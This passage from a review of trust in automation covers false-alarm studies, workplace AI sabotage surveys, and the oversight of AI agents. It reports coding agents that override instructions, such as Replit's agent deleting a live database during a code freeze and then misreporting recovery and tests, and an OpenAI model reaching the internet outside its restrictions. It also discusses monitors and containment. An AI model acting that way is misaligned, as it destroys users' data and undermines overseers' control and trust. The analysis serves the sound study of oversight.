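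Disuse can develop this way without any one serious failure. By the rule of thumb from the first section, someone who starts with no idea how often the alerts are true will, after one false alarm, estimate a 33% chance that the next is true, which is still a good reason to check it. After ten false alarms in a row, the estimate falls to 1 in 12, or 8%, which happens to match the true rate. With these numbers, about 42% of reviewers would find that their first ten alerts were all false.

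However, low trust in individual alerts does not justify ignoring them. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the reviewer spends about an hour for every harmful action caught. That hour is well spent if the action would have destroyed a customer's records, but not if it would only have misnamed a file. At Guam, 16,000 nuisance alarms at ten seconds each would have taken controllers about 44 hours over two and a half years. The actual burden was greater because each alarm also draws attention away from other aircraft, but it was small compared with 228 deaths.

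The reviewer who decides whether to check may see this differently, because every check takes five minutes, while the benefit is rare and mostly goes to somebody else.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Making an alarm less sensitive usually produces fewer false alarms but more misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested which kind of error does more harm. It is a technical report on work that appeared in a journal the next year.

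Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge. On half of the trials the gauge left its safe range, and they had to press a key as quickly as possible. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed on every trial, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Two groups had alarms that were right on only 60% of trials, one because it gave false alarms and the other because it missed failures. The experimenters told these students which kind of error to expect.

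The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people distinguished real failures from normal readings. Higher is better.

| Alarm | Record over 80 trials | Average time to report a failure | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 true alarms | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 failures missed | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

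The students with the false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm, even though their alarm sounded for every failure. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to true ones or not at all.

In this experiment, people mostly slowed down. The students still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, but Dixon and colleagues think they double-checked the gauge first. The checking wasn't very successful, because they also reported a failure after 35% of false alarms.

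Misses had a more limited effect. Students whose alarm often stayed silent during a failure learned to watch the gauge themselves, and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. When it did sound, they responded as fast as people with the perfect alarm (0.37 seconds compared with 0.41). Their trust was well calibrated, since the alarm was always right when it sounded but often missed failures.

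The students with false alarms did not separate the two so well. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have trusted its silence and ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even on trials when nothing was wrong and the alarm stayed silent, they controlled the drifting target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge anyway. One possible reason is that false alarms are annoying and people notice them immediately, whereas they may discover a miss late or never, so false alarms may damage their opinion of the whole system.

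Each group had only eight students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, and not every experiment has found the same pattern. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots, missed dangers appeared to do more harm than false alarms. Which error does more harm probably depends on the task, including how hard it is to check an alarm and how much attention people need for their other work.

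### Controllers who did not stop listening

Air traffic controllers hear many false alarms, so they should show the cry wolf effect if anyone does. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated how many of the alerts in US facilities were nuisances. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft may come too close.

| Type of control | Conflict alerts | Minimum safe altitude warnings |
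|---|---|---|
| En route | 62% | 91% |
| Near airports | 44% | 61% |

If 91% of altitude warnings were nuisances, about one in eleven was worth having, almost the same as in the worked example. These figures are estimates based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. If a controller ignored a real danger that resolved itself, the method might have counted that alert as a nuisance.

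*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African airspace were false. The study also warns that when different alarms share a sound, controllers who learn to disregard a useless conflict alert might also disregard an altitude warning, even one with a good record.

But false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to study 497 alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other.

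Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar, so an alert usually concerned two aircraft they knew about, and they could recognise a false one at a glance. The students had to do arithmetic to check their alerts. False alarms probably do less harm to people who can quickly and independently check whether an alarm is true.

The controllers' alerts were also true about half the time, far more often than the 8% in the worked example. Five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate cry wolf effect. The study is good evidence that experienced people can work with many false alarms without starting to ignore alerts, but it does not show that they could do so however high the false alarm rate.

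It also provides little evidence about the cases where a warning matters most. A controller who acts before the alert would have been safe without it, but Flight 801 needed the alert because the controller was not monitoring the flight. Records of ordinary alerts contain few cases like that.

Counting ignored alerts is a poor way to measure disuse. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of these alerts were very brief. An alert needs no response if it disappears before anyone can act on it or if the controller has already solved the problem. To find out whether operators have started disregarding alerts, researchers have to look at true alerts that still required action.

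### A delivery robot that some wards liked and others kicked

Unlike the staff at Guam, who could get rid of their alarm through official channels, hospital staff who dislike a delivery robot usually have no official way to remove it. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied how people in one hospital reacted to an autonomous robot that carried supplies between units. The post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine, but the medical units resisted it.

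*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a short account of the research, reports that some staff kicked the robot. One worker on a post-natal ward called it "my buddy", but staff on a cancer ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it could not tell whether it was interrupting at a bad time.

Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the work on the medical units, where staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot made more work than it saved. The corridors there were also busy and cluttered, so the robot broke down more often. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that the post-natal unit had fewer critical situations and less multitasking, and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the robot with linen.

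The same kind of robot drew opposite reactions from different units of the same hospital, so its design alone can't explain them. This comparison is the closest thing here to a natural experiment, but it can't separate the effects of workload and failure, because the units with the heaviest workload also had the most breakdowns. The two probably made each other worse. A robot stuck behind a trolley is a minor problem on a quiet ward but a serious nuisance to a nurse with a patient in trouble.

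The stuck robot and the false alarm both repeatedly interrupt people who have other work to do, while much of the benefit of these systems goes to someone else. Kicking a robot, however, is closer to losing one's temper than to deliberate sabotage.

### What surveys count as sabotage

Recent surveys suggest that deliberate obstruction of AI at work is common. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, ran the best-known ones with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The first, in 2025, covered 1,600 American employees and executives at companies using AI (The Star's *Survey*, 2025). The second, in 2026, covered 2,400 people in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them senior executives.

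In the 2025 survey, 31% of employees admitted to something Writer classed as sabotage, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025) reports a figure of 41% for Generation Z, the youngest employees. In the 2026 survey, the figures were 29% for all employees and 44% for Generation Z, according to Angelo's *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (2026).

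These numbers depend on a very broad definition, which in 2025 included putting sensitive company information into unapproved tools, using software the employer had not approved, and failing to report security breaches. An employee who secretly uses a favourite chatbot instead of the company's may be breaking a rule, but is hardly trying to stop the spread of AI and may trust it too much.

Only about one employee in ten had done anything more drastic, such as deliberately producing poor work, tampering with performance metrics or refusing to use AI. Even this group mixes disuse with sabotage in the ordinary sense. Refusing to use a tool may be wise or foolish depending on the tool, but faking its results corrupts the evidence a company needs to decide whether the tool works.

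The South Korean news article *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (이, 2026) reports that Gartner, another research firm, uses a similarly wide definition of "AI sabotage" and divides it into three types. Some employees pretend to go along with AI, or to be bad at using it, and carry on as before. Others secretly use unapproved tools. A third group spoils the results by distorting instructions or leaving out data. Gartner also predicts that because of this resistance, companies will fail to recover about half of what they invest in AI by 2028. The forecast is hard to assess because many AI projects could disappoint even without sabotage.

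*Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (Human Resources Director, 2026) quotes Jamie MacLennan, Asia-Pacific head of Telus Health, which sells health services to employers. MacLennan says the company's research is finding "a significant number" of staff who sabotage their employer's AI strategy. The article gives no percentage and does not define sabotage.

All three companies benefit if employers believe they face a hidden problem. A firm that sells AI agents may also prefer to hear that AI projects fail because workers undermine them rather than because the agents are poor. But employees have good reason not to admit sabotage, even in a survey, so the true rate of serious tampering could be higher than one in ten.

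### Whether errors or threatened jobs cause obstruction

Neither these surveys nor the hospital study links sabotage to a single observed error, so the claim that one visible failure leads staff to sabotage an AI system is a guess. A company could look for a link by comparing the dates of the system's errors with records of later tampering. Researchers could also show one group of workers an error and see whether they then fed the system worse data than a group that saw none.

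The reasons people give point mostly elsewhere. Angelo reports the answers of employees who admitted sabotage in the 2026 survey:

| Reason | Share of those who admitted sabotage |
|---|---|
| Fear that AI will take their job | 30% |
| Concern about security risks | 28% |
| AI reduces their creativity or value at the company | 26% |
| The company has carried out its AI strategy badly | 26% |

Fear for their jobs was the most common reason employees gave for obstructing AI, but only narrowly. Of the 29% of employees who reported obstruction, 30% mentioned this fear, which is about 9% of all employees. Complaints about security or a badly run strategy could well include experience with tools that failed. Errors may therefore contribute to obstruction, especially when they keep happening and management does nothing about them, but we can't tell from the answers how often.

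Executives have given staff reason for the fear. In the same survey, 69% of them were planning layoffs related to AI, 60% were considering dismissing employees who refuse to adopt it, and 77% said that people who don't become proficient won't be considered for promotion. Such threats may also lead staff to hide their resistance, since pretending to use a tool is safer than openly refusing. MacLennan blames the way employers talk about AI. If staff hear that AI will take their jobs, he asks, "why would staff not behave negatively or destructively?"

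The strongest evidence that workers can resist AI that hasn't failed comes from South Korea's games industry. The same Korean article describes a union survey of 1,078 workers in which 80.3% said AI had made their work more efficient and 77.3% said its introduction made them feel insecure about their jobs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 57.6% said both. Most of them were apparently worried even though the tool worked. The article doesn't mention any question about whether they had obstructed the AI.

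Of 169 union members at a call centre for the country's national health insurer, 78.1% said they tended to refuse the company's demands to use AI, and 88.8% thought AI would eliminate their jobs. Open refusal by union members is closer to a labour dispute than to sabotage. A union also has an interest in showing that its members are worried.

Better AI should reduce obstruction if errors are the main cause, but could increase it if the main cause is fear of losing jobs, because a system that keeps failing is less likely to replace staff. Writer's overall figure for sabotage barely changed, from 31% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while AI systems improved a great deal. The comparison is inconclusive because the first survey covered only Americans and the second covered several countries, but it gives no sign that sabotage disappears as AI improves.

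Workers' lack of say may matter as well as fear. Only 26.7% of the games workers said that management and labour were holding formal talks about AI. Merchant (2026) argues in *Why office workers are turning against AI* that attitudes to AI at work depend mainly on power. He cites an analysis of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, in which company leaders wrote most favourably about AI. Power is a plausible explanation, but leaders also spend less time correcting a tool's mistakes than the people who have to use it every day.

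Gartner recommends that companies explain how jobs will change and involve staff in designing new ways of working and the standards for judging performance. It reports that employees who understand their future role and feel confident in the value of their work use AI up to 24% more. This is at best a correlation, and confident employees may simply have safer jobs. An agreement that South Korea's metalworkers' union signed with employers in November 2026 goes further. Companies must tell the union before they introduce AI into members' work or personnel management. If the union asks for a review, companies can proceed only after both sides agree on measures for jobs, training, safety and privacy.

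## Coding agents that deleted data or crossed a limit

Surveys of workplace sabotage rarely link what staff did to a particular AI failure. That link is easier to make with coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's files. When an agent destroys something, its user often complains in public within days, and some users keep posting about the tool for months.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

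In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and leaving most of the programming to AI. On the ninth day the agent deleted his app's live database, which, according to Fortune (2025), held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

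Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that it kept making changes anyway. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran the commands that wiped the data. Replit used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so nothing blocked those commands.

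The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he could not restore it. This was false, and he later recovered the data.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and acted against explicit instructions. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". This account is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour even when that explanation is wrong. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin also said the agent had falsely reported passing its software tests. The agent wrote a letter of apology at his request, but he said it left out the worst facts.

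Lemkin described all this as lying. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance explains its claim about recovery at least as well. Ignoring the freeze looks more like an integrity violation, because the agent had the instruction and acted against it.

Lemkin's most avoidable mistake was believing, at first, what the agent told him about recovering the data it had just deleted. He was furious with the agent over the deletion but did not check this claim. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it.

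### "Never" lasted four days

On 18 July Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," in a post reproduced by NDTV. By 22 July he was using it again. According to Athrappully, he said that other platforms wouldn't be much better and that he now knew this one better than the others. These reasons were practical and did not involve forgiveness. The graduate students who kept using chatbots that invented references often had practical reasons too.

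His later posts show his use of the agent recovering well before his stated trust in it.

| When | What Lemkin said about trust | What he was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | He would never trust Replit again | Dealing with the deletion |
| 22 July 2025 | Replit was familiar and its rivals not much better | Using Replit again |
| After a month in which he released three apps | Agents are "powerful but cannot be trusted" | Building with agents but keeping his main content away from them |
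| Late 2025 | The Replit agent is "part of my team" | Running more than ten apps built with AI |

The third row comes from SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* and the last from SaaStr (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quickly called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. It also improved its tools for restoring a project, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and began work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent but it could not change anything.

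Unlike an apology, separating the databases makes the same accident less likely even if the agent follows instructions no better than before. But SaaStr noted that Replit still had no way to enforce a code freeze, so when Lemkin went back to using it, the agent could still break the rule he had repeated eleven times.

He protected himself by limiting what he gave the agent. He kept more than ten years of articles on an older website that it could not access. For a calculator that estimates what a start-up is worth, he worked out the statistics elsewhere and had Replit build only the interface. Even so, an AI agent's rounding error skewed some valuations by 37% and nobody caught it for three weeks, but he kept building.

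After more than 100 days, Lemkin wrote in another SaaStr post that he knew before starting a project whether it would work with the agent. If he was right, his trust had gained what Lee and See call functional specificity, because he had learned which jobs suited the agent. The app whose database the agent deleted was not one of those jobs, and it had still not been released when he wrote about the three apps that had.

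The "part of my team" post deserves somewhat less weight because Lemkin wrote it after giving a talk at Replit, and his company runs events that promote AI. Replit had also released a new version of the agent by then, so he was partly trusting a different system. Unlike the pumps in the dairy plant, AI products often improve beyond their condition before the failure, so an old failure becomes a worse guide to their reliability with each major update.

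### Thirty breakdowns of control

Lemkin's case attracted attention because he had a large audience. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) looked for less famous failures on the public pages where users report problems with the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). A broad search found 1,161 reports. Yan screened 106 of them, most chosen because a script had ranked them as especially informative, and reconstructed 30 episodes from those that qualified.

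Yan included only reports that showed what the user wanted, what limit they expected the agent to respect, and an action or change with real consequences. Yan then compared the limit users thought they had set with what the software enforced.

| How the limit failed | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded when the agent opened files in one way but not in another |
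| The user treated a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | An agent told to show old notes before deleting them deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| The control itself failed | 3 | An agent deleted a branch of a project despite active rules against it |

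Most of these people had trusted a setting, a rule file or a label on the screen rather than the agent's judgement, and in 17 cases they were wrong about what the setting, file or label covered. Such an error shows that the user has been giving the agent more freedom than they intended, perhaps for weeks, though it does not show that the agent is bad at programming.

Nobody described noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five after it but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. Yan's requirement of real consequences would normally exclude cases where a user spotted a dangerous command in advance and refused it, so the figures don't measure how often users stop failures.

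Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, the user didn't try to intervene or the result is unclear from the report. One user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed the changes without checking for unsaved work. In three episodes, the software instead blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised, which could also reduce users' trust in it.

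People who described what they did next relied less on the agent to follow a written rule and more on mechanisms they could inspect. One added a program that checks every file change by the agent's helpers before it happens. Another moved safety rules to a place where the agent would always load them. A third refused to press "Continue" until it was clear which earlier steps the agent would repeat.

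Yan does not say how many people made such changes. Most reports end once the user has found a workaround, so the study can't show whether the new habits lasted or trust recovered. Yan coded every episode alone, with some codes proposed by an AI assistant, and did not carry out a planned consistency check. People who write detailed public reports are also mostly experienced developers, and someone who uninstalled the agent may never have filed one.

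### Using an agent while trusting it less

A control that limits damage can make it sensible to keep using an agent that one trusts less. In the first section's example, a success gained 1 point, a failure lost 60, and the threshold for using a system was 98.4% reliability. With those stakes, a user who estimated an agent's reliability at 99% and lowered this to 90% after a deletion should stop using it. But if a backup reduces the loss from a failure to 5 points, the threshold falls to 5/6, or 83%, and the user should keep using the agent even though their trust has not recovered.

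This may be what happened when Lemkin went back to work with his main content out of the agent's reach. He did not mention the new safeguards when he gave his reasons on 22 July, so the safeguards can't fully explain his return, but they made it less reckless.

Users also need to understand the control to get this calculation right. If there is a one-in-five chance that the backup doesn't cover what the agent deletes, the average loss from a failure rises from 5 to 16, and the threshold rises from 83% to 94% (16/17). A user who rates the agent at 90% is then below the threshold and should stop using it. In Yan's 17 cases of unclear coverage, people were making this decision with the wrong estimate of the loss from a failure.

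### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Individual failures are weak evidence of what most users do over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has far more data, drawn from the company's own records of Claude Code. By default the tool asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

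Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step, which means they seldom need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs changing.

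That reading is plausible, and it means the rise in interruptions isn't a sign of falling trust. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped it because they had all the help they needed.

The rise in automatic approval is weaker evidence of growing trust than it appears because, as Anthropic acknowledges, some new users may have wanted to turn off approval requests from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

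Its list of limitations does not mention users who quit. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run unchecked and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, the share who let it run unchecked doubles to 40% (20 of 50), although nobody has changed their behaviour. An imbalance that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Departures could also hide some of the growth in trust if people who approve everything suffer more damage and leave more often.

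The experienced group was unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged almost five a day. A later Anthropic report gives an average of 20 hours of use a week, but that figure also covers only people who still use the tool.

Anthropic's figures also don't identify which users had experienced a serious failure. Most users may never have had one, or many may have had one and returned. To distinguish these possibilities, the company would need to follow the same users before and after a failure and count those who never came back. It has much of the data for this, since it can link Claude Code sessions over time.

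Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may well have stepped in less because the agent had improved. These figures don't show how staff reacted to its mistakes.

A user who lets an agent run unchecked can't catch a bad command before it starts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, and many of those are as ordinary as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones. Whether the user is watching during those eight matters more than how often they interrupt overall.

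### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Companies that build agents also have to decide when to use them again after a failure. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access, which it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

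One incident can justify a pause this broad because it disproved part of OpenAI's safety case, the company's written argument that the training was safe. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. That put every other run that depended on the same restrictions in doubt, even those that had gone well so far. Use without tools didn't depend on the restrictions in the same way, and OpenAI's description of the pause didn't include it.

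OpenAI also said that before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This meant it could keep gathering evidence about its safeguards while the models stayed out of ordinary use, which an operator who simply switches a machine off cannot do.

Waiting would have shown the company very little. If incidents serious enough to stop work happen about once every two months, 11 days without one would occur about 83% of the time even if nobody had fixed anything. The company would learn much more by trying to get through the repaired restrictions. Yan's users made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they added checks they could inspect instead of just waiting to see whether the agent behaved.

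OpenAI also changed its rules. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It described full safety cases, like those for aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. By November the company was training its models offline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a run now halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

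Like Replit's separate databases, these containment measures do not require the model to have become more trustworthy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes alignment tests before staff use a model widely. These tests measure how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The main weakness of the arrangement is that OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its own conditions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company told the press it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. A company that loses money and time with each day of a pause has a reason to become confident quickly. Eleven days may have been enough, but outsiders could not judge this without seeing the test results.

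The company did not expect the new safeguards to end the problem and said it would probably have to "hit pause" again. Condon counted this pause as its second in three months. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described an earlier pause, after staff saw a long-running model fail in ways that previous tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests, which can catch the same failures if they recur. But the September incident exposed a different weakness, in the restrictions around the model.

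## Arranging the work of staff who oversee AI agents

An organisation that puts an agent back to work after a failure usually needs staff to watch it and to approve, correct or stop what it does. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review code written by AI, warns that these staff may approve plausible work without proper scrutiny or reject useful work despite good evidence for it.

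Managers should aim for calibrated trust, which sometimes means letting trust fall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave people worse off than having no aid. The threshold will depend on the task and the stakes, but overseers should stop using an agent for tasks where they find it falls below that threshold. Managers who hurry to restore overseers' trust in such an agent are encouraging them to approve work they should reject.

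Little of the evidence comes from people who oversee agents for a living. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines developers who use software agents, most work on oversight consists of either concepts and frameworks or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Most practical advice is therefore inferred from studies of students, online volunteers and operators of simulated machines.

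### Reviewers see an unusual sample

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. A monitor flags 10 for review, and 6 of those turn out to be bad. The reviewer sees an agent that fails 60% of the time, although its known failure rate is 0.6%. The rule of thumb from the first section gives a 42% chance (5/12) that the next action is good if the reviewer counts only the flagged actions, and a 99.3% chance (995/1,002) if the reviewer counts all 1,000.

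Most alerts here are true, and the agent looks worse to reviewers than it is. If most alerts were false, reviewers might come to think badly of the monitor instead.

The known rate is too low if the monitor misses anything. If it catches three quarters of bad actions, there were really 8, and the true rate is 0.8%. To look for missed failures, a manager could add 90 randomly chosen unflagged actions to the queue. The reviewer would then have ten times as many actions to check and would see about 6 bad ones in 100, which is closer to the true rate but still several times higher. Even if all 90 extra actions were fine, as many as 30 missed failures could remain among the 990 unflagged actions, at the 95% confidence level. Showing the reviewer the total number of actions next to the flagged ones takes much less work.

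It seems unclear whether overseers mistake the failure rate in their queue for the agent's overall failure rate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids, and a reviewer who sees mostly failures has more reason to do so.

People who approve finished work can have the opposite problem, because they don't recognise failures when they see them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. Such a reviewer could keep trusting a bad agent for months. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives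 the example of an A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte, in which invented research and quotes were discovered only after publication.

### Distrust that spreads between agents

In an organisation with many agents, one agent's failure may also make staff trust the others less. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but people seemed to combine their experience of both into a single judgement. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid separately.

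According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the journal article *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) tested aids that were 75%, 85% or 100% reliable and found that an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. Later experiments found similar effects with four gauges and with eight, even though only one of the eight was unreliable. False alarms spread distrust more than misses did.

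Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine that a plane's oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a faulty fuel warning light in a rental car. They report that people also lost trust in unrelated devices, such as the autopilot and the brakes. But the main statistical test covered all five devices together, including the one that failed, so it does not by itself show that trust in the other four fell.

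These results conflict with those from the simulated dairy plant, where a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This may be because people busy steering a drone find it easier to keep one overall impression than two separate ones. But participants in the four-gauge experiment had no second task, so a lack of attention can't be the whole explanation.

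People also generalise from one organisation's AI to another's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, most of whom read about a government algorithm or a government employee that had made serious errors. In one study, people read that Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 when both states used an algorithm and 4.84 when both used a person.

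The gap was about the same size among people who worked or had trained in computing or high technology, and scores on a 16-question test about AI made no detectable difference to it. The best explanation for the gap was that participants thought algorithms were more alike than people are.

When Longoni and colleagues told participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common, their expectation that a second algorithm would fail fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. The main comparisons lacked a group that had read about no failure, so they don't measure how much the failure itself changed expectations. The results still suggest that staff will judge agents more separately if someone explains how the agents differ.

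The explanation has to be true, however, and AI agents often do have a lot in common. Five agents that run on the same language model may share its weaknesses, so one agent's failure can be a good reason to trust the other four less. What matters is the cause:

| Cause of the failure | Agents that staff should also doubt |
|---|---|
| A weakness in the language model | All agents that run on that model |
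| A badly written rule file | Agents that use the same file |
| A gap in network restrictions | Agents behind the same restrictions |
| Wrong data supplied for one job | Agents that used the same data |

A manager who doesn't yet know what caused a failure can't tell staff which other agents to distrust. Until the manager finds the cause, it is reasonable to watch every similar agent more closely, even though this slows down some that have nothing wrong with them.

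### When an AI system corrects a person

Some organisations use AI to check people's work and people to check the AI's. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found that trust in a person fell when the AI caught that person's mistake, but they found no increase in trust in the AI.

In this experiment, 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In the versions with an error, the adviser at first failed to notice an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found it in a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked for a check, or the assistant flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule. The table shows how willing people were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

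| How the work was checked | No error | Error, then correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

Trust in the adviser seems to have fallen least when the AI checked automatically, but the differences between the three drops could be due to chance. Trust in the AI assistant did not detectably rise after it caught an error. That may be partly because the assistant was always right, and participants never saw how it reached its conclusion.

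Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 166 people who watched a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. Errors again lowered people's opinions of the technician but hardly affected their trust in the AI. But this time the kind of check affected how people rated the technician's expertise. Averaged over scans with and without errors, the rating was 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician used a reference book.

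Both studies tested clients who depended on an expert, and neither tested oversight staff. If the results carry over to oversight, colleagues may think less of a reviewer whom an AI monitor visibly overrules, even when the final result is right. Reviewers would then have a reason not to ask for checks or not to mention corrections. Automatic checks on everyone's approvals would remove that choice, and the ultrasound study suggests that they may even make reviewers look more competent. Unlike the AI in these experiments, a real monitor will sometimes be wrong, and its false alarms could embarrass reviewers whose approvals were correct.

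Adding a person to check the AI can also raise trust before that person has done anything. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about one state's faulty algorithm rated another state's algorithm as less likely to fail if a person made the final decision (4.30) than if it worked alone (5.39). They knew nothing about how well that person checked. An organisation that announces "human oversight" after a failure may therefore regain trust before its reviewers have shown that they can catch the AI's errors.

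### Telling staff about failures or letting them see some

The easiest remedy is to tell staff in advance how often the agent fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) show in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that a general warning may do little. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm during two of the ten faults in training.

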